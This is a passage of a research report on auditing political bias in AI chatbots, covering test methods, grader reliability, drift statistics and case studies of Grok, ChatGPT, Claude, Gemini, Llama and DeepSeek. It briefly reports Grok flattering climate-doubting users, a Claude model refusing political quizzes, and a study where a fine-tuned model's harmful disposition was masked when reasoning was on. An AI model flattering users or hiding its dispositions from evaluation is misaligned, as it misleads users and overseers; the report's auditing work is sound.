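| Swedish writing tasks (Chalmers University of Technology) | Yes, compared with real parties |
| Forced choice of candidates (Convovo) | Yes |
| Ratings by Americans (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall) | Yes, as people perceive it |
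| Anthropic's paired prompts | No |
| OpenAI's bias score | No, though it separates liberal from conservative questions |
| Consistency scores (Phan and colleagues) | No |

Phan and colleagues use a training judge that rates each answer from 1 for left-leaning to 5 for right-leaning and rewards the midpoint, so a scale that records the direction of slant is practical. But the tests most like ordinary requests for help mostly don't record direction, and several of the tests that record it rely on choices that users rarely ask a model to make.

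### How far models lean left

Researchers using quizzes, parliamentary votes and readers' ratings have all found a left lean in most models released up to 2025, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Three such different methods are unlikely to have all produced this result by accident. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed models scored as much more culturally progressive than models anyone can download.

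Results from 2026 are less uniform. Grok now recommends Republicans when forced to choose, and GPT recommends Democrats. GPT looked balanced in the Swedish study but gave mostly left-leaning arguments in Schaul's test for the Washington Post. The two tests used different methods and different standards of balance, since the middle of Swedish politics may well be to the left of the American middle. There is good evidence that most large models other than Grok lean left under standard test conditions, but it is much less certain how much of that lean reaches people in ordinary conversations.

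Part of the lean could also come from efforts to make models accurate. Phan and colleagues cite a study by Fulay and colleagues, which found that training models to be truthful moved them to the left. Conservatives might reply that the people who decide what counts as true in the training data have leanings too. The finding doesn't settle that argument, but it means a developer could make a model less accurate by pushing its score to zero.

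### Who does the grading

Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, and OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5. A grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Anthropic's results show little sign of crude favouritism, since two competitors scored above its own models, and its published materials let others check the work. Outsiders can check less of OpenAI's work, because it published sample questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions.

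A developer's training can also overlap with its test, even when the developer isn't trying to inflate the score. Anthropic rewards Claude for traits very close to the ones its test measures, so a rising score may partly reflect training on similar requests. Phan and colleagues reduced a similar risk by using one company's model as the judge in training and another company's model as the judge in testing.

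If many models share a bias, switching to another company's grader won't remove it. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19% of far-left content but only 2% of far-right content. A grader with these biases could report a slant that doesn't exist or miss a real one, so people from both parties should check a sample of its verdicts.

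Better graders still wouldn't settle what to measure. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall notes that the Trump administration demanded AI free from ideological bias without saying how to define or measure that bias. A vendor selling GPT-5.5 could therefore cite its 90% score for even-handedness, while an official who wanted to drop the product could cite its 38% score for consistent tone.

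## How can an auditor detect a political shift over time and find its cause?

A single test shows how a model answers on one day, so an auditor has to repeat the test to detect a political shift. The auditor also has to keep everything else the same, which takes some care because the news, the grader model and the developer's software can all change between runs. Showing that a government contract caused the shift takes more evidence.

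### Setting up the audit

The auditor needs two sets of paired prompts. A public set, such as Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, lets anyone repeat the test, but a developer can train its model on those pairs. A secret set of similar pairs would show whether that had happened. If a model's score rises from 95% to 98% on the public set and stays at 95% on the secret one, the developer has probably trained for the test, perhaps without meaning to. The secret prompts won't stay secret forever, because the auditor has to send them to the developer's computers to get answers. The auditor could replace some of them each year and publish the retired ones so outsiders can check old results.

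Prompts also become outdated. Debevc and colleagues note that the Political Compass Test has hardly changed since 2001, although some of its issues may no longer be part of public debate. An auditor can add new topics, but should keep reporting results on the original ones separately.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for testing models daily or weekly, partly to catch changes that developers don't disclose, but concedes that this is costly and complex. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Kulp (2025) puts the total at more than 16 million answers. The work cost about $45,000, including free credits from OpenAI and Google, or roughly 0.3 cents an answer. Essays would cost more than those very short answers, but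 a weekly run of 1,350 pairs needs only 2,700 answers from each model, so a university or a newspaper could probably afford one.

The auditor should save every answer in full, with the date, the settings, the model requested and the model that replied. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models in September 2025 which start-ups to fund, and repeated the test a year later. The two prompt files were identical, so the prompts couldn't explain any change. But the first run didn't record which model had replied, and by 2026 OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to check. Saved answers also make later comparisons possible, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) could compare Grok 4.3 with Grok 3 because it had the same conversations on file from five months earlier.

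If a developer still offers an old snapshot of a model, the auditor should test it on the same day as the current version. If only the current version's score has changed since earlier tests, the new release probably caused the shift. If both scores have changed, the cause may be how the developer runs its models, or the test itself. Testing an open-weight model on the auditor's own computer can help distinguish these causes, because nobody else can change that model. If its score changes too, something is wrong with the test.

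A dated snapshot of a model can behave differently over time. Facchini tested the same snapshot of GPT-4.1 a year apart, and its preference for founders from elite universities fell by about a fifth. Taken together, the nine biases the study measured changed by more than chance would explain, although none passed the strictest test alone. For four of the nine, the change over the year was at least four times the change in a repeat five weeks later. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. Anthropic promises that its snapshots stay the same, but the promise doesn't cover safety filters, default settings or infrastructure.

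Most people use apps, so the auditor has to test those as well as the programming interface (API) through which software sends requests to a model. The results may well differ, because developers can give the model extra instructions in an app. Anthropic adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, and a test through the API would normally miss them. Cen and colleagues left apps out because of limits on the number of questions and because apps adapted to a user's earlier chats. They would have needed new accounts every day. Accounts with no chat history are worth the effort, since Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, found that describing a persona to a model could shift its political answers even when the description didn't mention ideology. A reasonable compromise is to run the full set of questions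 through the API and a smaller sample through new app accounts.

Many models can reason before they answer, and the auditor should test them with reasoning on and off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model seemed no more self-interested than one trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. Nobody has shown that reasoning can mask political slant in the same way, but the extra run takes little effort.

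Finally, the auditor should save dated copies of each developer's system prompts, behaviour policy and release notes. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Facchini, Google disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's replies, so an auditor who read only the replies would have tested a different model without knowing it.

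### False alarms

A score can move for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's politics.

| What changed | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Inflation falls, so answers about the president's record become kinder | Ask mainly about settled history and lasting disagreements, and report current events separately |
| Officeholders | "The president" now means somebody from the other party | Name the person and the date, or invent a politician |
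| Grader | A new grader model marks vague answers more strictly | Freeze the grader, and regrade all the saved answers if it has to change |
| Search results | A search engine ranks different newspapers first | Test with search off and on, and save the pages the model retrieved |
| Chance | The model words its answer differently each time | Ask each question several times, and compare two runs of the same version |

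To account for changing facts, Cen and colleagues separated questions about the campaign from questions whose answers should have stayed the same, such as what Donald Trump's platform was before 2024. They also included 32 questions from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. If the answers to these 32 change too, the developer has probably updated the whole model, not just its handling of politics.

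Changing the grader is a serious problem because graders disagree more than a model's politics are likely to shift. When Anthropic compared Claude and GPT-5 as graders, their verdicts differed on 8% of the pairs. If most of those disagreements went the same way, switching graders could change a score by several points even though the model stayed the same. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the two graders' verdicts came in different forms, so Anthropic couldn't set exactly the same pass mark for both.

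The best remedy is an open-weight grader that the auditor downloads and never updates, and it need not be large. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) used a small Llama model on their own computers to label the stance of 3,117 answers. A second model checked the labels, and people who reviewed 60 of the results found 58 correct. A paired-prompt audit may need a stronger grader, because judging whether two essays are equally good is harder than labelling a stance.

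A frozen grader can be biased and still measure change. If it always scores conservative essays two points too low, that error cancels out when the auditor subtracts the earlier score from the later one. Kaplan points out that this fails when the model changes in a way the grader can't detect. For instance, a grader that ignores sarcasm would miss that a model had become sarcastic about one party.

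The auditor should keep a few hundred anchor answers that people from both parties have rated. Comparing the grader's scores with these ratings shows how well the grader matches human judgement. When a grader is too old to assess answers about current events and has to be replaced, the auditor can have the old and new graders score the same anchors and measure the gap between their scores.

To handle chance variation in a model's answers, it is better to ask each question several times and average the scores than to set the model's randomness to zero. The zero setting doesn't remove the variation. Cen and colleagues used it and still saw answers fluctuate, even in models with no internet access. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against it because it can change the behaviour the auditor is trying to measure.

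The auditor's own software can also cause a false alarm. In Cen and colleagues' data, the answers of several Claude and GPT models shifted on September 3, 2024, and stayed shifted. The researchers found no announced update to explain the change. Two rival companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day by coincidence. The companies may both have reacted to the same event, but the researchers also switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so they may have altered something else in their set-up. Testing an open-weight model on their own computer could have helped the researchers tell which explanation was right.

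### How small a shift can the audit find?

Suppose a model passes 95% of 1,350 pairs. Even if the model never changes, another set of 1,350 similar pairs would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent pairs, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1350}} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6 percentage points. A comparison of two versions contains the error of both scores, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 0.8 points.

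An auditor can detect a real change 80% of the time, at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, only if the change is at least about 2.8 standard errors. That is about 2.3 points here, or roughly 32 more failed pairs. The auditor would usually miss a drop from 95% to 94%, and would need about 7,400 pairs to detect a change that small reliably.

These figures treat the pairs as independent, but Anthropic's set has nine pairs on each of 150 topics. A model that treats one request about abortion unevenly may well do the same with the next. If results on the same topic have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of

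$$1 + (9 - 1) \times 0.1 = 1.8.$$

The 1,350 pairs then carry only as much information as 750 independent pairs, and the smallest change the auditor can reliably detect rises to about 3.2 points. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, so the auditor should estimate the real one from the data. Allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test that Miller examined.

Comparing the two versions pair by pair lets an auditor detect smaller changes, because both versions tend to fail on the same difficult requests. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the smallest detectable change would fall from 2.3 points to about 1.7, before allowing for topics. But Anthropic warns that scores can vary between runs by more than its reported margins of error.

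When few pairs fail, signed tilt has about the same standard error as the even-handedness score. A reversal from −5 to +5 points would not show up in the even-handedness score, but it is about 12 times the standard error of the difference in signed tilt, so the audit would almost certainly detect it. A sample of 100 pairs through an app is much less sensitive and would reliably detect only shifts of about 8.6 points or more.

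More frequent testing produces more false alarms. An auditor who compares six models with their earlier versions every month makes 72 comparisons a year, and should expect three or four to cross the 5% threshold by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model tests, can adjust the threshold for the number of comparisons, including any the auditor does not report, but this makes small shifts harder to detect. A simpler approach is to collect new answers from both versions after a first alarm, and to announce a shift only if it appears again.

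An auditor who finds no clear shift should report how large a shift could still be there. If the measured change is 0.5 points and its standard error is 0.8, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 1.9. The auditor can say that the model probably didn't move by more than two points, but not that it stayed the same.

### Finding the part that changed

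Before asking why a model's answers shifted, the auditor should find out which part of the system changed. If the developer publishes its system prompts, the auditor can test both the old and new models with both the old and new prompts. If the old model shifts when given the new prompt, the prompt caused the shift. If the new model has shifted even with the old prompt, the developer probably changed the training. If the app's answers have shifted but the model and prompt are the same, the app may have new filters or different search results.

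The timing of a political shift narrows down its possible causes. A new system prompt a day after an official's complaint would be suspicious. Training takes much longer than editing a prompt, so a model released the day after a contract award can't have been retrained because of the award, although the developer may have known about the negotiations for months.

### Did the contract cause it?

Economists often study questions like this with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in a group that an event affected with the change in a group that it didn't. Suppose an auditor measures how far two developers' models tilt towards the administration, before and after one of them signs a government contract. (The numbers are invented, and both models score 95% for even-handedness throughout.)

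| | Tilt before | Tilt after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | −4 | +2 | +6 |
| Non-contractor | −3 | +1 | +4 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +2 |

The contractor's model moved 6 points towards the administration. The other company's model moved 4 points without a contract, perhaps because both companies were correcting an old lean to the left. The contract therefore caused at most 2 of the 6 points, assuming that the contractor's model would have moved 4 points without it.

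A two-point gap is too small to be sure of. The calculation combines four scores, each with its own error, so its standard error is about 1.2 points. The auditor could reliably detect only a gap of about 3.4 points or more, or about 4.5 after allowing for related topics.

More prompts would reduce this error, but they can't make up for the small number of developers. Suppose six companies build the leading models and two have no contract. Those two would move least towards the administration by luck one time in 15, or about 7% of the time, because there are 15 ways to choose two companies from six. So even that result couldn't pass the usual 5% test, however many questions the auditor asked.

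The comparison group is also hard to find. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all received Pentagon awards in mid-2025, and federal buying rules apply to every company that wants to sell to an agency. A company without a contract may adjust its model to win one. In the example, if government pressure caused any of the 4 points that the method subtracts, the true effect is larger than 2. Foreign developers are less exposed to US pressure, but they may face pressure from their own governments. Alali and colleagues found that, when asked directly, DeepSeek gave answers that favored China on all five of their questions about the country.

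An owner's politics can also lead an auditor to overestimate a contract's effect on a model. An owner who supports the president may want both a government contract and a model friendlier to the president. The auditor would then see the model shift after the contract, though the company might have made the same change without it.

### Sharper tests

By swapping party names, an auditor can distinguish a model's favour for a party from a general change in its views. The auditor might ask the model to assess a budget speech by an invented Republican mayor, then change "Republican" to "Democratic" and ask again. Only one word differs, so a consistent gap between the assessments must come from the party label. A model that has simply become more conservative about spending would judge both mayors more harshly. Some gaps are reasonable, since a reader might find a proposal more surprising from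 one party than from the other. A gap that widens after a contract is therefore better evidence of favouritism than a constant one.

An auditor can also compare topics within one company. If a developer is trying to please an administration that cares a lot about immigration and diversity programmes, its model should shift more on those topics than on topics like farm subsidies or zoning, whereas a general correction would probably shift it on all of them. This test doesn't need a second developer, and an owner with broadly conservative views would not produce the same pattern unless the owner shared the president's priorities. The auditor has to choose the topics before seeing the results, because it's easy to find a pattern afterwards. Splitting 1,350 pairs into two equal groups also makes the estimate for each group less precise, so the gap between them would have to be nearly 5 points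 to be detectable. Topics that a president cares about are also in the news more, so the facts behind them change faster.

Comparing a model's government and public versions would show how far a political shift has spread. If only the government version shifts, the developer has kept the change out of the public one. If both shift in the same release, in the direction a contract clause requires, shared training is a likely explanation. Outsiders can test America.gov, which is open to the public, but they normally can't test the versions agencies use internally.

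The most persuasive evidence might come when a different party takes power. A model that leans towards the president's party because of its owner's politics should keep leaning that way under a president from the other party, while one that leans towards whoever controls the contracts should move back. The auditor may have to wait years for this, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times. Developers that sell to several national governments would give auditors more elections to study. A contract that ends early offers a similar test, if the developer doesn't expect to win it back.

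### Existing audits and what they can't see

Researchers have repeated tests on chatbots since 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions, according to Facchini. They also measured how often a version disagreed with itself when asked again, which Kaplan gives as 2.8% and 7%. Without that check, they couldn't have known how much of the difference was due to chance. Auditors can still use this method, though those models are long out of date.

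Some newer audits concern politics directly. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) tracks political bias across updates of GPT. Trakkr's Bias Index (2026) is based on putting the same published questions to each model many times with web search off. It shows the direction of any slant and how much the answers vary between runs. OpenAI built its own test partly to track ChatGPT's objectivity over time, but a developer has an interest in the result. None of these audits compares companies with and without government contracts, so they could reveal a shift but would provide little evidence of its cause.

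Auditors also lose access to old models. Facchini tested four models in 2025. A year later, developers had retired two of them, and the service hosting a third had withdrawn it from the access route the audit used. OpenAI plans to shut down the fourth in January 2027 after three months' notice, although its policy promises six. Facchini also checked six companies' terms and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. An auditor can reduce the damage by testing old and new versions side by side while both are available. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights for as long as the company exists, so it could let an auditor rerun a retired model.

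Facchini proposes that every reply should identify the exact version that produced it. This would take developers little effort and would remove much of the doubt about when a model changed, but it wouldn't show why. An auditor looking for the cause would need the developer's training records, the complaints it received from officials and the instructions in its government versions. Outsiders can't see these unless the company gives an evaluator access or a court orders it to hand them over.

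## Have models' political answers moved with their developers' government ties?

Grok's political answers moved to the right in 2025, and one study found a smaller rightward drift in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nobody seems to have published a study showing that a government contract caused either change. A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek sides with its own government far more consistently than the American models do, but Chinese law is a more likely reason than contracts.

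| Developer | Did the answers change? | Does the timing fit its government ties? | Is the cause known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes, mostly to the right | Partly: the best-measured change came just before its Pentagon award | Mostly the owner's complaints in July 2025; unknown for later changes |
| OpenAI | Yes, slightly | Partly: one measured shift dates from 2023 | No |
| Anthropic | Probably slightly, and one model began refusing political quizzes | Partly: the relevant training began before the 2025 order | No |
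| Google | Possibly, in a study of three companies | Unclear | No |
| Meta | No sign of it | No change to date | No change to explain |
| DeepSeek | No study of change, but its answers favour the Chinese government | Chinese rules on political content took effect in 2023 | Probably law and training data |

### xAI and Elon Musk

The timing of Grok's changes is the easiest to establish, because xAI promised in May 2025 to publish the chatbot's system prompts. The promise came after Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on "an unauthorized modification", according to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describe what followed.

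| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Grok says right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. Musk accuses it of "parroting legacy media" and promises a fix |
| July 6 or 7 | xAI tells Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it can support |
| Early July | Grok praises Hitler. xAI apologises and withdraws the "politically incorrect" instruction |
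| July 11 | xAI tells Grok not to "blindly trust" sources such as the mainstream media |
| July 14 | The Pentagon announces its award to xAI |
| July 15 | xAI restores the "politically incorrect" instruction |
| July 23 | Trump signs Executive Order 14319 |

The New York Times tested the effect of these edits by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. In May, Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but in July it said that data associated the left with more violent incidents.

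*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a paper from the think tank Brookings, found a similar shift with a different test. Researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in late 2025 and compared the results with scores from a 2024 study. Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass Test, but Pew Research's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings thinks fine-tuning, a form of post-training, most likely caused the shift. The system prompt seems a better explanation for what the Times measured, because xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and that version gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

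The Pentagon award is a weak explanation for the July changes. xAI made most of them before the announcement and all of them before the executive order. Talks about the award must have started before it was announced, so the dates don't rule out a link. But the slant was in the public chatbot on X, Musk's social network, and an agency would more likely buy something like the neutral business version.

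Musk's own opinions explain the changes to Grok much better than government ties do. In July 2025, when a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. According to Brookings, a new version the next day named low birth rates instead. Musk had fallen out with Trump in June, so the edits a few weeks later were probably not meant to please the president.

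In most cases an owner's politics and a government's wishes would be harder to separate. An owner who agrees with the president might slant a model out of conviction, to win contracts, or both, and the answers would look the same. The slant could also come before the contracts. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok despite complaints that the model violated the order, and if officials preferred Grok partly for its political slant, they were rewarding a slant that government money hadn't caused.

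A chatbot doesn't automatically share its owner's politics, though. Brookings also tested Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's social network, Truth Social. It cited mostly conservative sources but scored left of centre on both quizzes, probably because another company, Perplexity, supplies the underlying system. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative network Gab, did give conservative answers to almost everything, but it answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently when the researchers repeated them.

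Grok changed again in later releases. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk and then asked about abortion. The paper rated any position Grok took on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Grok 3, tested in February 2026, usually declined to take a position. When it did take one, the position roughly matched the user's politics, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3, tested in July, gave strongly liberal users answers between 3.9 and 4.7, while its answers to strongly conservative users were still at 0.8.

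An ordinary average would have hidden most of this change. If refusals count as 5, the middle of the scale, Grok's average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. Joan Timoneda, the political scientist who wrote the study, notes that the shift matches Musk's public statements but that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it. xAI released several models between the two that Timoneda compared, so the change is also hard to link to a particular contract or event.

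### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta

ChatGPT's models began moving right before any of the 2025 contracts. In *"Turning right"?* (2025), researchers at Peking University ran the Political Compass Test more than 3,000 times on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to ZME Science, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was squarely on the libertarian left, and the November 2023 versions of both models had moved slightly right but were still fairly liberal. The shift was statistically significant, and Gizmodo reports that it was larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.

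OpenAI released all these versions while Joe Biden was president, so models can evidently move to the right without pressure from a Republican administration. Euronews (2025) covered the study three weeks after Trump returned to office, when readers could easily mistake the shift for a response to him.

The Peking University researchers suggest three possible causes: different training data, interactions with users, or updates to the chatbot. They point out that GPT-3.5 had more users than GPT-4 and also moved further. But a fixed version of a model doesn't learn from its conversations, so users could have affected the result only if OpenAI used their conversations or ratings to train the next version.

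*Changing Tunes* tracked how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered the same 200 questions, on 12 political topics, every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right. The drift varied by topic and model, and often coincided with a new release. The models also hedged more over time.

This study is the best evidence of a gradual shift at the large developers, though we can learn little from it about the cause. All three companies received Pentagon awards in mid-2025, so the study has no developer without one for comparison. The researchers also based their questions on real changes in regulation, so if a policy changed during the 36 weeks, an accurate answer about it could have changed too.

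Brookings examined whether chatbots had changed with politics in Washington. It found no meaningful shift at the same companies and concluded that only Grok had changed. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a quiz that records each model's most frequent answer would miss a small drift. Both findings also depend on the language of the questions. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out in *Same Model, Different Politics?* that studies of drift usually assume a model leans the same way in every language.

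The companies talked about political bias much more after the order. OpenAI published its bias test on October 9, 2025, 11 weeks after Trump signed the order. Anthropic published its own on November 13, one week before the budget office was due to tell agencies how to apply the order. Both companies had a commercial reason to propose a way to measure bias before officials chose one. They may have influenced the rules, since the budget office's December memo mentions paired prompts, which Anthropic uses, as a test that agencies could ask about.

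OpenAI gives a different reason for its work, saying that people use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas, which works only if they trust it to be objective. It describes the test as the result of a "months-long effort" that built on an update in July. OpenAI's reported 30% fall in bias came with GPT-5, which it released on August 7, 15 days after the order. That is too little time to retrain a large model, so the order can't explain much of the improvement. Earlier pressure could have contributed. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, technology companies were already adjusting their policies in response to Republican complaints before Trump signed the order.

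OpenAI doesn't appear to have tuned its later models to please a Republican administration. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.8 on Timoneda's abortion scale, on the liberal side, when it knew nothing about the user. Its average rose to 8.4 for strongly liberal users and fell only to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. In October, when researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to pick candidates for the midterms, it chose the Democrat 97% of the time. Neither test would detect a narrower favour, such as gentler answers about the president's record.

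Anthropic was under more public pressure than OpenAI in autumn 2025. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused it of pushing liberal ideology and of seeking regulations that would benefit it. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the November report as part of the company's effort to prove its neutrality. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company but promised to keep standing up for the policies it believed in.

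Anthropic's work on even-handedness predates the dispute. Anthropic says it has trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024 and published bias reports since February 2025. Fortune corrected Roytburg's article, which had misdescribed when and why the training began. Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. The order came too late to have started this work, but it could have sped it up. By November 2025 Anthropic had added instructions on even-handedness to Claude's system prompt, and the timing of that change fits the pressure better than the start of the training does.

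Claude's behaviour changed with Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on September 29, 2025. Brookings found that its predecessor, Sonnet 4, regularly answered the political quizzes, adding context about the debate each time. Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often, and when it did answer, it sometimes said its choice was arbitrary. The release came two months after the order, so the order could have influenced the change. But Anthropic was already training Claude not to give personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control, and may simply have become better at it. Sonnet 4.5 also refused only 3% of the requests in Anthropic's own test, which suggests that it stopped giving opinions without becoming much less willing to help.

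The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026. If Anthropic had trained its models to be even-handed only to keep Pentagon business, it could have put less effort into this afterwards, but its reported even-handedness scores rose to 98% or 99% by the autumn. This is weak evidence that Anthropic had motives other than government contracts, because it still sold to civilian agencies and may have hoped to win back the military work.

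The developers' scores for consistent tone on matching left-wing and right-wing subjects don't show a common change after the order either. Phan and colleagues ran that test on older models as well as current ones:

| Developer | Consistency of tone in successive models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 28%, GPT-5 43%, GPT-5.1 32%, GPT-5.2 35%, the next model tested 29%, GPT-5.5 38% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 49%, Opus 4.1 30%, the next model tested 39%, Opus 4.6 34%, Opus 4.7 39% |
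| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 40%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41% |
| xAI | Grok 3 30%, Grok 4 27%, Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Grok 4.2 37%, Grok 4.3 25% |

Anthropic's score dropped after Claude 3 Opus, then partly and unevenly recovered. Google's hardly changed, and OpenAI's jumped with GPT-5, fell back and partly recovered. All four companies had similar Pentagon awards and faced the same order, so anyone who attributes the changes to these would have to explain why the companies' models behaved so differently. However, the scores don't measure political direction.

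There is less evidence about Google and Meta, partly because, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, researchers usually can't recover a chatbot's old answers. Gemini refused every question in the Brookings quizzes on the grounds that an AI has no political beliefs. Conservatives had attacked Google over Gemini's inaccurate historical images well before the order, so the company had a reason to be cautious whether or not it was selling to the government.

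Meta shows that a company can court an administration without its model's answers moving to the right, so an executive's public statements are a poor guide to what the company's model will say. In early 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for "too many mistakes and too much censorship" on its social networks. Brookings nevertheless found no meaningful move to the right in Meta's Llama or the other mainstream chatbots except Grok. Llama 4 also had the lowest even-handedness score and the highest refusal rate (9%) of the six models in Anthropic's 2025 test.

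### Did the models move, or were they corrected?

Many conservatives would see a rightward shift as correcting an old slant, and they have a good case. Most models leaned left on several kinds of test, so a developer that wanted a neutral model would have had to move it to the right. Objecting to any such shift assumes that the earlier position was neutral, which the evidence doesn't support.

Most of the models still lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, including Claude at 25 and Gemini at 28. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much that its conservative average could have been due to chance.

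Phan and colleagues found a similar order by asking models to choose between US policy proposals. They placed the results on a scale built from the simulated preferences of 38 politicians and party platforms, with Democrats at the negative end.

| Model or politician | Position |
|---|---|
| Joe Biden | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 |
| Mitt Romney | +9.5 |
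| Donald Trump | +9.7 |

The zero point on this scale depends on which politicians the researchers included, so it isn't neutral. Still, GPT-5.5 was much closer to Biden than to any Republican on the list, nearly a year after OpenAI's Pentagon award. If government pressure moved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it didn't move them past the middle.

Grok's shift is the hardest to describe as a simple correction. Grok is nearer the centre than GPT-5.5 by Phan and colleagues' measure, which supports Musk's view that it needed to move. But a neutral model should treat users of both parties alike, and Grok 4.3 adapts its answers on abortion to conservatives but no longer to liberals. It also loses some accuracy. On climate change, it scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it knew nothing about the user. But it sided outright with users who doubted the consensus in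 about a quarter of its answers to them, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

A change can also be both a correction and a response to pressure. A developer might know about a left-wing slant for years and fix it only when a president complains. Its users would get a better model, but the developer would have shown that a complaint from the governing party can change its model's answers. How it handles an equally well-founded complaint from the opposition would show whether it cares about political slant or about the president.

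### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

DeepSeek's support for its government is much clearer than anything researchers have found in American models. Alali and colleagues asked nine models about 24 political issues, using three wordings of each question. Five issues concerned China: its treatment of minorities, human rights in Xinjiang, its rule over Tibet, its claims in the South China Sea and its artificial islands there. DeepSeek sided with the government on all five, and minorities was the only issue where at least one wording produced the opposite answer. Only three of the other eight models' 40 answers on these issues favoured China.

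The American models didn't defend their own government in the same way. When asked whether US foreign policy is imperialist, all nine models said yes, including those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. One question can't show how a model treats the US government in general, but DeepSeek seems very unlikely to give the equivalent answer about China.

Chinese law probably affects Chinese models' political answers more than government contracts do. The duty to uphold "core socialist values" applies to any chatbot offered to the Chinese public, so DeepSeek would have a strong reason to support the government's positions even if it had no government customers. Companies also seem to adapt their models to the Chinese market. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi cite a 2024 study that found differences between the domestic and international versions of Chinese models.

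Training data probably contributes to political slant too. Alali and colleagues infer this from translating their questions, which changed models' answers more than any other technique in the study. Models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. Chinese text about Tibet, for example, presumably reflects the Chinese government's view more than English text does, because the government censors what people publish in China.

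Language can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also defended China in English, where GPT-5 gave the opposite answers. DeepSeek may have trained on more Chinese text, or its staff may have taught the model these positions in post-training. The study tested the model only once, so it can't show whether the model's answers changed after a new law or contract.

DeepSeek's alignment with the Chinese government is also narrow. In Timoneda's experiment, when DeepSeek took a position on abortion, it told strongly conservative users that almost all abortions should be illegal and gave liberal users strongly pro-choice answers. A test of left-wing and right-wing slant would therefore show that the model agrees with its users but would not detect its alignment with the government.

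## How well have separations between sales and judgement worked in other industries?

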